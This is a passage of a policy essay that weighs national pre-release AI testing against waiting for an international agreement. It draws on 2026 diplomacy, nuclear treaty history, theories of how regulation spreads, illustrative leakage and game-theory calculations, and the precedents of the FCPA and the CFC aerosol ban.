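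On 23 November, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, spoke by video to a summit in Barbados and asked member states to develop a global framework for managing AI risk "within the next year", backed by independent oversight (The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026)). He suggested that countries could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to HeadTopics' *UN chief Guterres calls for global AI risk management framework*. He wants comparable assessments, common terminology and more capacity in each country to test models locally, rather than identical rules everywhere (WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026)). Countries could start building all three at home. But Guterres leaves office at the end of December, and his successor,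 whom member states had not yet chosen, will have to decide how hard to push for the deadline.

### Talks between the United States and China

Donald Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, had met three times in 2026 by the end of November. At their September summit in Washington, they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and hold a dialogue on AI by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). As Xi went home, Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and that a country in the lead doesn't open up its technology to the other side, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

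Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). No other public plan had brought the two governments so close to cooperating on testing. The exchange is politically possible because it would leave each side free to test or not. A week later, the incident channel was still largely undefined, and public statements did not explain who would staff it or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)).

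Bessent emphasised the weapons result of the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November. He said the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Neither government put this in a written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI.) The two presidents plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

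### Britain's decision to seek agreement first

Britain has chosen almost the opposite order to the one Hassabis recommends. Andy Burnham, prime minister since July, told a committee of senior MPs on 30 November that common international principles should come before a dedicated AI law (Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026)). Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, for 2027, and Burnham wants the group's leaders to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety at their summit on 27 and 28 November that year.

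The compact would have four parts, which 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

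It is too early to tell whether the third part will become a testing regime. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, is due to publish proposed standards before the Miami meeting. Few people know what form the compact will take, according to the Greek site Enikos, which summarised a Politico analysis. Burnham will probably avoid any substantial move in Miami and begin private talks instead.

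There are decent reasons for this approach. Burnham told the UN in September that he wanted "a single set of global principles and standards" (NDTV's *UK To Put AI At Heart Of Its G20 Presidency In 2027*). A single set would spare developers from meeting different requirements in every country. He also thinks Britain can act as an "honest broker" because of its institute's expertise and its relations with the EU, the United States and China (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). Britain also depends on American goodwill. Darren Jones, a former Cabinet minister, wrote that Britain's institute has special access to American models, which is partly why the government wants to stay aligned with Washington (Nation.Cymru's *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules*).

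Burnham's precedent is the financial crisis of 2008, when Britain brought the leading economies together (The Business Times' *UK’s Burnham to announce new AI defence partnership with US*). That episode shows the G20 can act quickly, but it gives little support for delaying domestic law, because the leaders who met in London in 2009 could pass their decisions to bank regulators that each country already had. No regulator in Britain has equivalent powers over frontier models.

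*Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, published in September by Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, found that British regulators have no power to test AI systems before release or to block dangerous ones. The AI Security Institute has no statutory powers either and relies on developers to cooperate. The committee wants a new law and a single AI regulator. Its chair, the Labour MP Alex Sobel, said that these protections could not wait until the feared harms had happened. The government's reply on 20 November emphasised the role of existing regulators.

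Other politicians agree that international action is needed but want Britain to commit to more. Jones urged Burnham to sign the Finnish call and broker an agreement with Washington on mandatory testing. Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, wants a treaty to pause work on superintelligent AI, with an agency modelled on the IAEA. A committee of MPs has been considering whether the law should require companies to submit models for independent tests. Sobel has introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, but it lacks government support, and bills of this type rarely become law (Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*).

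Some critics also doubt that international agreement is the real reason for the delay. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the most powerful models, as Hansen recalls in *Burnham, neoliberalism and AI*. That November a minister said he would legislate within a year, with a bill meant partly to make companies keep their voluntary promises on testing. In March 2025 Chi Onwurah, who chaired the Commons technology committee, feared that the government was holding the bill back to please the Trump administration, and anonymous Labour sources had told The Guardian the same, according to Jackson. This all happened under Burnham's predecessor, before anyone had proposed a Manchester Compact. It suggests that a British law might have stalled anyway, though it doesn't show that Burnham's reasons are insincere.

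Burnham conceded that the world couldn't wait for the November 2027 summit to act (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). He may have meant only that other governments should adopt safeguards earlier in Britain's presidency. He has given no timetable for a British law. If the government introduced a bill after the summit, Parliament would probably not pass it before late 2028, and its requirements might take effect even later.

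Britain's approach differs less from Hassabis's plan than it appears to, because Britain began testing without waiting for an agreement. It created its institute in 2023 and is delaying only the power to compel testing. That delay may already have weakened the institute's work. The Business Times reported that Anthropic withheld its latest model from the institute, and no British law prevents a company from doing so. Jones suggested that Britain could pursue mandatory testing and an agreement with Washington together. Parliament could, for example, require companies to submit models now and let ministers add the compact's standards later.

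### Why agreement is so difficult

The history of nuclear testing shows how much an international agreement depends on verification. In the early 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to stop test explosions, but they couldn't agree on how many inspections each would allow on its own soil. The United States wanted seven a year, and the Soviet Union offered three. The treaty they signed in 1963 therefore left out underground tests, which were the hardest to tell from earthquakes. A secret training run would be even harder to detect, since outsiders can see little of what happens in a data centre. A rule that covers only public releases is easier to check because anyone can see that a model is on sale, which is an advantage of agreeing on pre-release testing before attempting anything more ambitious.

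Secrecy makes sharing information difficult even among allies. British scientists helped build the first atomic bombs, yet Congress cut Britain off from American nuclear secrets in 1946. Secrecy also limits the Paris Call, whose public repository will hold only results that aren't sensitive. A finding that a model could help someone make a pathogen would matter most to other governments but be the least suitable for publication.

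Distrust between the United States and China affects what either will accept. On the Monday of the week Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Bessent said afterwards that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American labs to keep their lead (AsiaOne). Chinese officials could reasonably suspect that a safety agreement that slowed their developers was another way to preserve that lead, and American officials could suspect that China would sign and then cheat.

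The Trump administration also objects to international regulation in principle. In Shenzhen Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, though he added that it had some bad elements and that "we have to be careful" (VOA). Other governments are obstacles too. In September every G20 member, including China and Russia, backed American-led principles that favour existing regulators over new ones and prioritise demonstrated harms over hypothetical ones (TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026)). Testing for loss of control is a precaution against a harm that hasn't yet happened on a large scale, so these principles make it harder to argue for.

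Countries also want different things from the talks. According to the Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance*, Xi Jinping has criticised the idea of AI as a "game of rich nations", and India, Brazil and South Africa helped to shape a broader digital agenda at the Johannesburg G20 in 2025. Many poorer countries worry more about missing the benefits of AI than about the risks of models they cannot build. Their governments might support testing in return for computing power or training for their experts, but negotiators would then have to agree on those as well.

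The G20 works by consensus, so any member can block any sentence. Before the Miami summit, the United States planned to ask the group not to build anything new to govern AI (The Next Web's *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*). If it holds that position through 2027, the Manchester Compact can contain only what Trump will accept. The Johannesburg summit adopted its declaration while the United States stayed away, which shows that the other members can reach an agreement without it. But an agreement on frontier testing without the United States would leave out the government with the most direct authority over the leading labs. The "coalition of the willing" that British officials have talked of, as The National reports, would face the same problem.

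After countries sign a treaty, it often still needs to be ratified before it takes effect. The Council of Europe's AI treaty needs five ratifications, including three from the organisation's member states. Some treaties require many more. The treaty to ban all nuclear test explosions, which opened for signature in 1996, must be ratified by all 44 countries it names. The United States signed on the first day, but the Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, and it is still not in force thirty years after it opened for signature.

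### How long nuclear agreements took

Altman, Stubb and Davey all look to the IAEA as a model, but it took years to create. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to a new UN commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every nuclear activity that could lead to a bomb. No country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working, while the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and either order required one side to trust the other. The Soviet Union also insisted on keeping its veto. The commission approved the plan that December, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further.

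Countries kept building nuclear weapons during the talks. The United States exploded two bombs at Bikini Atoll in July 1946, a few weeks after Baruch's speech. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, and Britain followed in 1952. The IAEA opened in 1957 with a much smaller role than Baruch had proposed. It would promote peaceful nuclear energy and check that countries did not divert the materials it safeguarded to military use. France tested a bomb in 1960 and China in 1964. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968 and came into force in March 1970, almost 24 years after Baruch spoke. By then five countries had nuclear weapons, and the American stockpile had grown from about nine bombs to a peak of more than 31,000.

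The treaty was still worth having. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers in the 1970s, and today there are nine. The treaty is only part of the reason, since American security guarantees also persuaded several countries not to acquire nuclear weapons. But a late agreement can still do a lot of good, so the long wait is no reason to give up on one.

AI testing is more comparable to reactor safety than to the control of nuclear weapons. In 1954 the United States passed a law requiring private companies to get a licence to run a reactor, and other countries set up their own regulators. The first binding treaty on the safety of nuclear power plants dates from 1994, eight years after the Chernobyl disaster, and came into force in 1996. If the United States had insisted on a treaty before licensing reactors, it would have waited four decades.

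The Cold War made nuclear diplomacy unusually slow, and governments have sometimes reached agreements much faster. They negotiated the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals in about nine months, although several countries had already restricted those chemicals at home.

### The case for agreement first

The best argument for putting an agreement first is that no state can contain some risks alone. If an AI system far more capable than people escaped its developer's control, it would endanger every country, and those that had tested their own models carefully would be no safer than the rest. American tests might stop an American company from releasing such a system, but a developer elsewhere could build one a year later. In the earlier algebra, the value of home testing, n, is small for this kind of risk, while the value of an effective agreement, V, is enormous. If V were a thousand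 times n, home testing would do more harm than good if it cut the chance of an agreement by more than 0.1 percentage points.

Scher and colleagues wrote their draft treaty to address this danger. They work with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that studies the risks of superintelligence. Their draft would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the threshold that Belfield described. It would also ban research that brought superintelligence closer or made the limits harder to verify. Countries would track advanced chips and gather all but small clusters in registered facilities, where inspectors could check how owners used them. The draft gives the lead to the United States and China because a ban that left out either would fail, and it relies on inspection at every stage because neither trusts the other.

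The authors concede that the political will for such a treaty doesn't yet exist, and that advances in AI could make the treaty less effective. Kaplan's disclosure about Anthropic's training runs makes the second problem more serious. As developers learn to do more with less computation, a fixed limit on computation allows models that are more dangerous, and inspectors have to watch smaller clusters of chips. Supporters of a treaty therefore also have reason to fear a long negotiation.

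National testing could obstruct an agreement in two ways. First, countries that build separate systems may be unwilling to abandon them later, as happened with electrical plugs. Most countries had already wired their homes for their own designs when an international commission published a common one in 1986, and very few adopted it. Second, test results might reassure people too much. If an American body certified each new model as safe, voters and officials could lose interest in a treaty that limits what companies build, even though the certificate would not cover models trained in secret abroad.

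These are good reasons to design national tests that other countries can use, and to be modest about what a pass means. They are weaker reasons to postpone testing, since a treaty like MIRI's would itself need experienced testers. The fear of false reassurance is reasonable, but British experience so far suggests the opposite. When Burnham asked for a global agreement on 30 November, he relied on a letter from the AI Security Institute, which Britain had set up three years earlier without waiting for a treaty. The letter warned that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable evidence they will be adequate for much more capable systems (The Straits Times).

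## How one country's rule spreads abroad, and what it costs to go first

Hassabis's essay doesn't explain how American tests would spread to other countries. People who study regulation have found four ways a national rule can spread. A company that faces different rules may follow the strictest one everywhere, because separate versions of a product cost more. Other governments may copy the rule. Companies already subject to the rule may lobby for their foreign rivals to face the same requirements. Or the first country may demand compliance in exchange for access to its market or to something else it controls.

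### The California effect

The political scientist David Vogel coined the term "California effect" for the tendency of strict Californian rules to spread to other places. According to *The impact of California's environmental regulations ripples across the U.S* (Ma and Woods, 2022), his examples include energy limits on appliances, labels on hazardous materials and building codes. His main example is car exhaust. Federal law has let California set its own limits since the late 1960s, and since 1977 it has let other states adopt California's limits instead of the federal ones. Carmakers didn't want to lose California's large market, and once they had designed cleaner cars for it, they had less reason to resist the same limits elsewhere.

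Governments also copied car emission standards from richer countries, though no treaty required it. By about 2013, 67 countries had done so, 36 of them developing countries. A country that exports cars to strict markets gives up little by applying similar limits at home.

Other Californian rules have had less influence. Fredriksson and Millimet (2002), in *Is there a ‘California effect’ in US environmental policymaking?*, found that California had at best a minor effect on what other American states spent on reducing pollution between 1977 and 1994. This may be because much of that spending was on factories. A Michigan carmaker has to meet California's emissions limits to sell cars in California, but a Michigan steelworks can sell steel there without meeting California's limits on factory pollution.

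Rules about products therefore seem to spread more easily than rules about how companies make them. Pre-release testing regulates the product, while a cap on training computation regulates how it is made. If AI is like cars and steel in this respect, the tests Hassabis proposes have a better chance of spreading than a national cap would.

### When companies follow one rule worldwide

The legal scholar Anu Bradford studied the same tendency in European law. Bradford (2012), in *The Brussels Effect*, set out when companies will follow one jurisdiction's rules around the world although no other government makes them. Five conditions have to hold:

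1. The jurisdiction has a large market.
2. It has the expertise and the legal powers to enforce its rules.
3. It chooses stricter rules than other places do.
4. The rules apply to something that can't easily move away. Consumers mostly stay where they are, but investors can send their money to another country.
5. Separate versions for separate markets would be unlawful, technically difficult or too expensive.

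Bradford judged in 2012 that only the European Union had this kind of influence across many areas of law, including privacy, competition, health and the environment.

An American testing rule would meet the conditions on market size and mobility. Few developers would give up American customers, and a lab that moved its headquarters abroad would still have to pass the tests to sell to them. The United States also has the expertise, but no law yet gives a testing body power over releases, and voluntary testing falls short of a strict rule.

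It is harder to judge whether companies would make separate versions. Training is so expensive that a developer that retrained a model to pass the American tests would probably sell the safer version everywhere. Anthropic did something similar in June, when it responded to an order about foreign users by switching off two models for everyone. But software is easier to adapt than a car. A company can add a filter for users in one country, or launch there a month later. If a model failed the American tests and its developer couldn't fix it, the company might still offer it in countries without a test. An American rule would therefore help people abroad most when the developer could fix the problem.

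Daniel Drezner, another political scientist, puts more weight on governments. In *All Politics Is Global* (2007), he argued that worldwide rules depend on agreement among the great powers, meaning governments with very large internal markets, then chiefly the United States and the European Union. When these powers agree, they can bring most other countries along. Otherwise, each gathers allies around its own standard, or everyone signs a common text that nobody enforces. The summit declarations on AI look much like that last outcome. If Drezner is right, an American test would spread among countries that depend on the American market, but would reach China only if Beijing wanted something similar for its own reasons.

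A country with a large market can also bargain with access to it. The United States has used entry rules to raise standards for foreign oil tankers and airlines, and Belfield and Amodei would both make access to advanced chips conditional in a similar way. Bargaining can win over governments that would never copy the rule on its merits, but it requires the first country to turn away customers it would like to have, and it has less effect on a country that can buy elsewhere.

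### Leakage

A national rule can also push an activity into countries that don't have the rule. Suppose that a country hosts a share r of some harmful activity and bans it, and that a fraction L of the banned activity reappears abroad. The net reduction in the world total is

r(1 − L).

For testing, the same formula gives the share of the world's frontier models that gets tested. A country that hosts 75% of frontier development and loses a fifth of it would cover 0.75 × 0.8 = 60%. One that hosts 10% and loses half would cover only 5%. These numbers are made up, but they show why going first makes more sense for the United States than for most countries.

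The formula is based on a project being no more dangerous after it moves than before. If it became k times as dangerous, perhaps because the new host had weaker security, a ban would reduce the world's danger by r(1 − kL). With k = 3, a ban in a country with 75% of the world's activity would reduce the danger by only 30% if a fifth of that country's activity moved abroad. If more than a third moved, the ban would increase the danger.

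A market-access rule limits one kind of leakage, because a company that moves abroad must still comply unless it gives up the country's customers. But people in other countries can still use untested models, and their attacks can reach the country that requires the tests. Open-weight models make this worse. Evidence that few companies relocate therefore wouldn't prove that leakage was low.

### When acting alone pays

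Leakage affects how much a rule achieves, but whether a country gains from adopting the rule also depends on what other countries do. In a simple example, two countries, A and B, each decide whether to test. Testing costs a country 2 units, and a country that tests alone loses another 3 because its companies are at a disadvantage. Each country gains 4 when the other tests, because foreign models become safer. The table shows A's net gain for three values of the benefit it gets from its own testing. B's position is the same with the names reversed.

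| A's benefit from its own tests | Both test | Only A tests | Only B tests | Neither tests | A's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8 | 1 | 4 | 0 | Test, whatever B does |
| 4 | 6 | −1 | 4 | 0 | Test only if B does |
| 1 | 3 | −4 | 4 | 0 | Don't test, whatever B does |

Acting alone is worthwhile for a country if the home benefit exceeds the cost of testing plus the competitive loss, which here total 5. If the benefit is between 2 and 5, testing is worthwhile only if the other country also tests. Below 2, a country does better by leaving testing to the other, although both would be better off if both tested. Only an enforceable agreement can help in that case.

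When the benefit is 4, A can come out ahead by testing first, because once A tests, B's best choice is to test too, which gives B 6 instead of 4. If the figures are gains per year, A loses 1 a year while it tests alone and gains 6 a year after B follows. Over ten years, A ends up better off than if neither had tested, as long as B follows within about eight and a half years.

This depends on where the lost business goes. In the table, A's companies lose 3 and B's companies gain nothing from it. If B's companies instead took all of that business, B would get 7 by holding back and 6 by following, so it wouldn't follow. A first mover should therefore worry more about a direct rival than about a country whose companies sell something else.

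Hassabis's tests would probably fall in the top row for the United States. If compliance is as cheap as Belfield estimates, even a modest benefit at home would outweigh the cost. A long pause in development would be much more likely to fall in one of the other rows.

### Partial coverage now or full coverage later

The value of an early start also depends on how long an agreement would take. In an illustrative ten-year calculation, national testing covers 60% of frontier models from today, after allowing for leakage, and an international agreement covers all of them after T years. One year of full coverage counts as 1.

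Suppose first that a country could have either national testing or an international agreement, but not both. National testing would give 0.6 × 10 = 6, and waiting would give 10 − T. These are equal when T is 4, so waiting is better if the agreement arrives in under four years and worse if it takes longer.

But a country that starts testing at home can usually join an agreement later. The next table assumes that an agreement would take three years if the country waited, and varies how long it would take if the country started first.

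| What the country does | When an agreement arrives | Value over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Waits | After 3 years | 7.0 |
| Starts now | After 2 years | 9.2 |
| Starts now | After 3 years | 8.8 |
| Starts now | After 5 years | 8.0 |
| Starts now | After 7.5 years | 7.0 |
| Starts now | Never | 6.0 |

Starting first is better here unless it delays the agreement by more than four and a half years. More generally, if national testing covers a share s and the agreement is T years away, the longest delay worth accepting is sT/(1 − s) years, or 1.5T when s is 60%. If the agreement were only a year away, a delay of more than 18 months would make waiting the better choice.

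Waiting can also end without an agreement. Even if starting national testing first ruled out any agreement, waiting would be better only if the talks had more than an 86% chance of success. This assumes that the talks would either succeed in three years or fail for good.

The case for waiting is stronger if models become more dangerous, because the later years then matter more. Counting each of the last five years three times raises the break-even wait in the either/or case from four years to six. Testing 60% of models may also give much less than 60% of the protection, because a single untested model could cause a catastrophe. If partial coverage were worth only 0.2 a year, it would be worth waiting up to eight years for the agreement. But governments might have to weaken the tests to get everyone to sign. If the agreed tests were 70% as good as the national ones, the break-even wait would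 fall from four years to about a year and five months.

### The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act

The United States went first in banning foreign bribery, with the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA) of 1977, and economists could measure some of the results. In the mid-1970s, after Watergate, investigators found that American companies had been paying foreign officials to win business. *Enforcing the FCPA* (Brewster 2017) reports that the Senate unanimously asked for anti-bribery rules in trade negotiations in 1975, but that a Senate report the next year said American action shouldn't wait for an international convention. The FCPA banned American companies, and foreign companies listed on American exchanges, from bribing foreign officials. It also required listed companies to keep accounts that would make bribes hard to hide.

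Several senators expected the law to give American negotiators more leverage, but the negotiators made little progress. Talks at the UN failed because of the Cold War and a dispute over whether all payments to South Africa's apartheid government should count as illicit. Other countries refused to treat bribery as a trade issue in the Tokyo round of tariff talks. Later, at the World Trade Organization, they asked for better access to the American market in return for anti-bribery rules, and the United States refused. Meanwhile, countries such as Germany and Britain let companies deduct foreign bribes from their taxable income.

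In a 1981 survey by the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, more than 30% of respondents that did business abroad said American companies had lost sales because of the bribery ban. This is weak evidence, since the companies had an interest in getting the law relaxed. GAO's *Impact of Foreign Corrupt Practices Act on U.S. Business* also found that the Act had changed business practice in ways that should reduce illegal payments.

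### What the law cost American business

In the best-known estimate of the damage, *Forbidden Payment*, the economist James Hines (1995) looked at four measures of American business activity in countries where bribery was common and found that all four indicated a sharp fall after 1977. He concluded that the law had weakened American companies' competitive position without much reducing the importance of bribery, which means that L in the leakage formula was close to 1.

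Other researchers dispute this. Graham (1984), in *The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act*, compared America's market share in countries where the law was said to discourage trade with its share elsewhere, and found no difference. Wei (2000), in *Local Corruption and Global Capital Flows*, pointed out that investors of every nationality avoid corrupt countries, so a study of American investment alone can mistake this general aversion for an effect of the law. Using investment from 12 countries in 45 others, Wei found that Americans were no more put off by corruption than other investors. However, comparing nationalities doesn't show whether Americans invested differently after 1977, so his result weakens Hines's explanation without ruling it out.

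In *Policeman for the World* (2020), Christensen, Maffett and Rauter reviewed the early research and judged most of it closer to Hines. American companies invested less in highly corrupt countries, and companies not subject to the law largely took their place. The evidence is too mixed for a precise estimate of the early law's cost, but it would be rash to assume there was none.

Arbatskaya and Mialon (2017), in *The Impact of the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act on Competitiveness*, use a model to explain why a law that binds only one side can backfire. An American and a foreign company compete for a government contract by offering a better product and by paying bribes. If only the American company risks a fine for bribery, its chance of winning falls. If the American company was the favourite before the fine, the contest becomes closer and the foreign company bribes more. If it was the underdog,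 both companies put less into the product. If both risk the fine, both bribe less.

Presidents limited the burden on American business by rarely enforcing the law. Brewster counts only 40 cases from 1977 to 1996, and the ten largest fines averaged less than $10 million. This weakens the arguments on both sides about going first, since the law was less of a burden than its critics feared but can't have done much against bribery. Officials could also leave an AI testing law largely unenforced if they were afraid of handicapping American labs.

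### The treaty of 1997

Some of the companies that the law put at a disadvantage lobbied for its repeal. Others, led by General Electric, worked through the International Chamber of Commerce for a treaty that would impose the same ban on their foreign rivals. The members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, signed a binding anti-bribery convention in December 1997, twenty years after Congress passed the law.

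Brewster thinks the convention would almost certainly not exist without the American law, because the law gave companies and politicians a reason to keep asking for a treaty. That seems right, but the law wasn't enough by itself. Economists had come to see corruption as a serious obstacle to development, and the World Bank changed its policy in 1996. Bribery scandals in Europe made it hard for governments there to defend the practice, and the campaign group Transparency International took advantage of this. Little evidence suggests that waiting would have been quicker, since American diplomats had been seeking an agreement before the law passed.

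The treaty helped the United States enforce its own law. Foreign governments now accepted that bribery abroad was a crime and began to supply evidence against their own companies. American agencies brought 428 cases from 1997 to 2016. By the end of that period, seven of the ten largest penalties were against foreign companies, including $800 million against Germany's Siemens. Christensen and colleagues date the surge in cases against companies to the mid-2000s and also credit new accounting law, a wider legal definition of bribery and settlements that let companies avoid trial. But nearly all the foreign companies American agencies pursued came from countries that had ratified the treaty, which supports Brewster's account.

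Leakage fell after the surge. Investment from OECD countries in highly corrupt ones, relative to the size of the investing country's economy, dropped by about 2.9%, and Americans cut back no more than other OECD investors. Countries outside the OECD made up only part of the difference. Bribery is much harder to count than investment, and these figures don't show how many bribes the law prevented.

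Even a large coalition leaves gaps. *The OECD Anti Bribery Convention Changing the Currents of Trade* (2024) estimates that after the convention, members' exports of standardised goods to more corrupt countries fell by 13.1% relative to other exports, compared with 3.3% for specialised goods. One likely reason is that a corrupt official can easily buy standardised goods from a company that still pays bribes. Many members also left enforcement to the Americans, and in 2014 well over half of all members had never prosecuted anyone for bribery abroad.

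AI testing should be easier to apply to foreign companies than the FCPA was. To prove bribery, prosecutors needed bank records and witnesses in other countries, and for two decades foreign governments rarely helped. A tester needs the model, and a foreign company that wants American customers would have to provide it. But the FCPA's critics worried mostly about contracts in third countries, where a test required for the American market would not protect American companies from untested rivals.

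### The pause of 2025

Donald Trump called the FCPA a "horrible law" in 2012 because he thought it put American companies at a disadvantage. In February 2025, as president, he ordered a 180-day pause in most enforcement. The Justice Department effectively ended the pause on 9 June with guidelines that gave priority to cases involving drug cartels, national security and harm to American companies, according to Mondaq's *Global Anti-Corruption Insights* (2026). The department took action against three companies that year. The SEC brought no new bribery cases in 2025 and had brought none in 2026 by the summer.

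Prosecutors still pursue individuals, and one former sales manager pleaded guilty on 30 October 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *Top 10 International Anti-Corruption Developments for October 2026*, 2026). Corporate cases have become rare. By July the Justice Department had listed only one for 2026, in which the grain company Scoular agreed to pay more than $10 million over bribes to Mexican officials (McBride, *The State Of FCPA Enforcement*). Nephew (2026) concludes in *A Year Later* that the pause, along with staff cuts and the reversal of some sanctions, weakened both enforcement at home and American leadership against corruption.

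A president can thus undo much of a national rule's effect without asking Congress to repeal it. The treaty hasn't prevented that, but it means other countries have anti-bribery laws of their own to enforce. In 2026 the EU passed a new directive against corruption, and Britain's Serious Fraud Office reached its first settlement in several years of the kind that spares a company a trial if it keeps to the terms, according to Mondaq's summer edition of *Global Anti-Corruption Insights*. Kozlov (2026), in *Obstacles to Europe’s Emerging Role in Global Anti-Corruption Enforcement*, sees signs that Europe is willing to uphold the rules without the United States. It is too soon to tell whether European prosecutors will bring as many cases as the Americans used to.

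## The American ban on CFC aerosols and the Montreal Protocol

A few months after it outlawed foreign bribery, the United States banned most spray cans that used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol followed nine years later, whereas a treaty on bribery had taken twenty, and nearly every country has complied with the protocol. The American ban helped bring it about, but much less directly than one might assume from the order of events.

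### The hypothesis of 1974 and the ban of 1978

CFCs are stable, non-toxic and cheap, and companies used them in refrigerators, foams, solvents and, above all, spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that this stability made CFCs dangerous. Most gases break down or wash out in the lower atmosphere, but CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, where radiation splits them and releases chlorine. Chlorine destroys ozone and is not used up in the reaction, so a single atom can destroy many ozone molecules. The ozone layer absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer, and a 1971 estimate had linked each 1% loss of ozone to 7,000 more cases a year.

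Nobody had yet measured such a loss. An executive at DuPont, an American company with nearly a quarter of the world's production capacity, told a Senate panel that the hypothesis was "purely speculative", as Sunstein (2007) recounts in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*. Many consumers stopped buying the sprays anyway, and in 1975 Johnson Wax announced that it would give up CFC propellants. The amount of CFCs released from American aerosols fell from 511 million pounds in 1973 to about 300 million in 1977, according to EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978). (EPA is the Environmental Protection Agency.)

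In March 1978 EPA and two other agencies ordered an end to non-essential CFC propellants, with exemptions for products such as some medical inhalers. Aerosols had made up more than half of American CFC use in the mid-1970s. According to EPA's *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (1993), the ban cut the use of CFCs in aerosols by about 95% and eliminated nearly half of the country's total CFC consumption. Part of this decline came before the ban took effect. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (1977) had published an estimate that the aerosol industry might lose $169 million to $267 million a year for four years. Consumers would save money, because sprays without CFCs typically cost 8 to 19 cents less.

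Aerosols were the easiest part of the CFC problem to solve. Regulators saw spray cans as a frivolous use of CFCs, according to a summary of Parson's *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (1993), and manufacturers could switch to other gases or mechanical pumps. Refrigerators and air conditioners had no ready alternative.

### European opposition and the return of CFC use

The United States was not the first or only country to act early. Sweden announced a ban in January 1978, and Canada, Norway and Denmark also restricted CFC aerosols, according to Today in Conservation's *Sweden Bans CFCs in Aerosols (1978)* (2018). But the European Community, the largest producer and exporter, did much less. *Ozone Diplomacy* (2019), an essay on the negotiations, reports that in 1980 the Community adopted a 30% cut in aerosol use from 1976 levels.

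European governments relied heavily on their chemical companies for advice. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, recalled in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (2005) that he had found an official Community instruction drafted on the letterhead of Atochem, a French producer. The American market did not force Europeans to change either, since a factory could easily fill cans with one propellant for the United States and another for Europe.

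American manufacturers lost an estimated 20% of the global market because of the ban, according to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997). Much of that loss reflects lower American use rather than leakage. If a country with half of the world's CFC use cuts its use by nearly half, its share falls to about a third even if use elsewhere doesn't rise. CFCs were also expensive to transport relative to their price, so companies produced them close to their customers. The ban seems to have reduced American producers' sales at home more than it moved the use of CFCs to Europe.

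A bigger problem was growth in the uses that the ban didn't cover. World production of the two main CFCs fell from roughly 810,000 tonnes in 1974 to 600,000 in 1982, then climbed almost back to its 1974 level by 1987. EPA reports that by 1985 the United States was using more CFCs than before 1974. The comparison is probably with the early 1970s rather than the peak, because the American share of world use had dropped from nearly half to 29%. Emissions would have been higher without the ban, but it also left American producers with spare capacity, which kept CFCs cheap and may have encouraged some of the growth.

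Officials had meant to go further. In 1980 EPA found that the other uses of CFCs were dangerous too, but it did nothing more during Ronald Reagan's first years as president, according to *We Saved the Ozone Layer. We Can Save the Climate*, by the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group. DuPont and other companies had formed the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy to resist new rules. Maxwell and Briscoe found that the Alliance hardly had to lobby, because the public had lost interest once CFCs were gone from spray cans. New reports from the National Academy of Sciences also lowered the forecast loss of ozone to between 2% and 4%. DuPont stopped funding its research on substitutes.

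International talks did no better. Edward Parson, a scholar of environmental policy quoted by Sunstein, called the first efforts "an unmitigated failure". In 1982 some American delegates said that they would not have banned aerosols if they had known in 1977 what they had since learned. The next year the United States asked other countries to adopt its aerosol ban, which would have cost Americans almost nothing. The Europeans preferred a cap on production capacity, which they already had, and the talks were deadlocked through 1984.

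In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer. It committed them to cooperate on research and monitoring, but they couldn't agree on limits on CFCs. They agreed to hold scientific and economic workshops and then return to limits, by 1987 if possible.

### Why American producers changed sides

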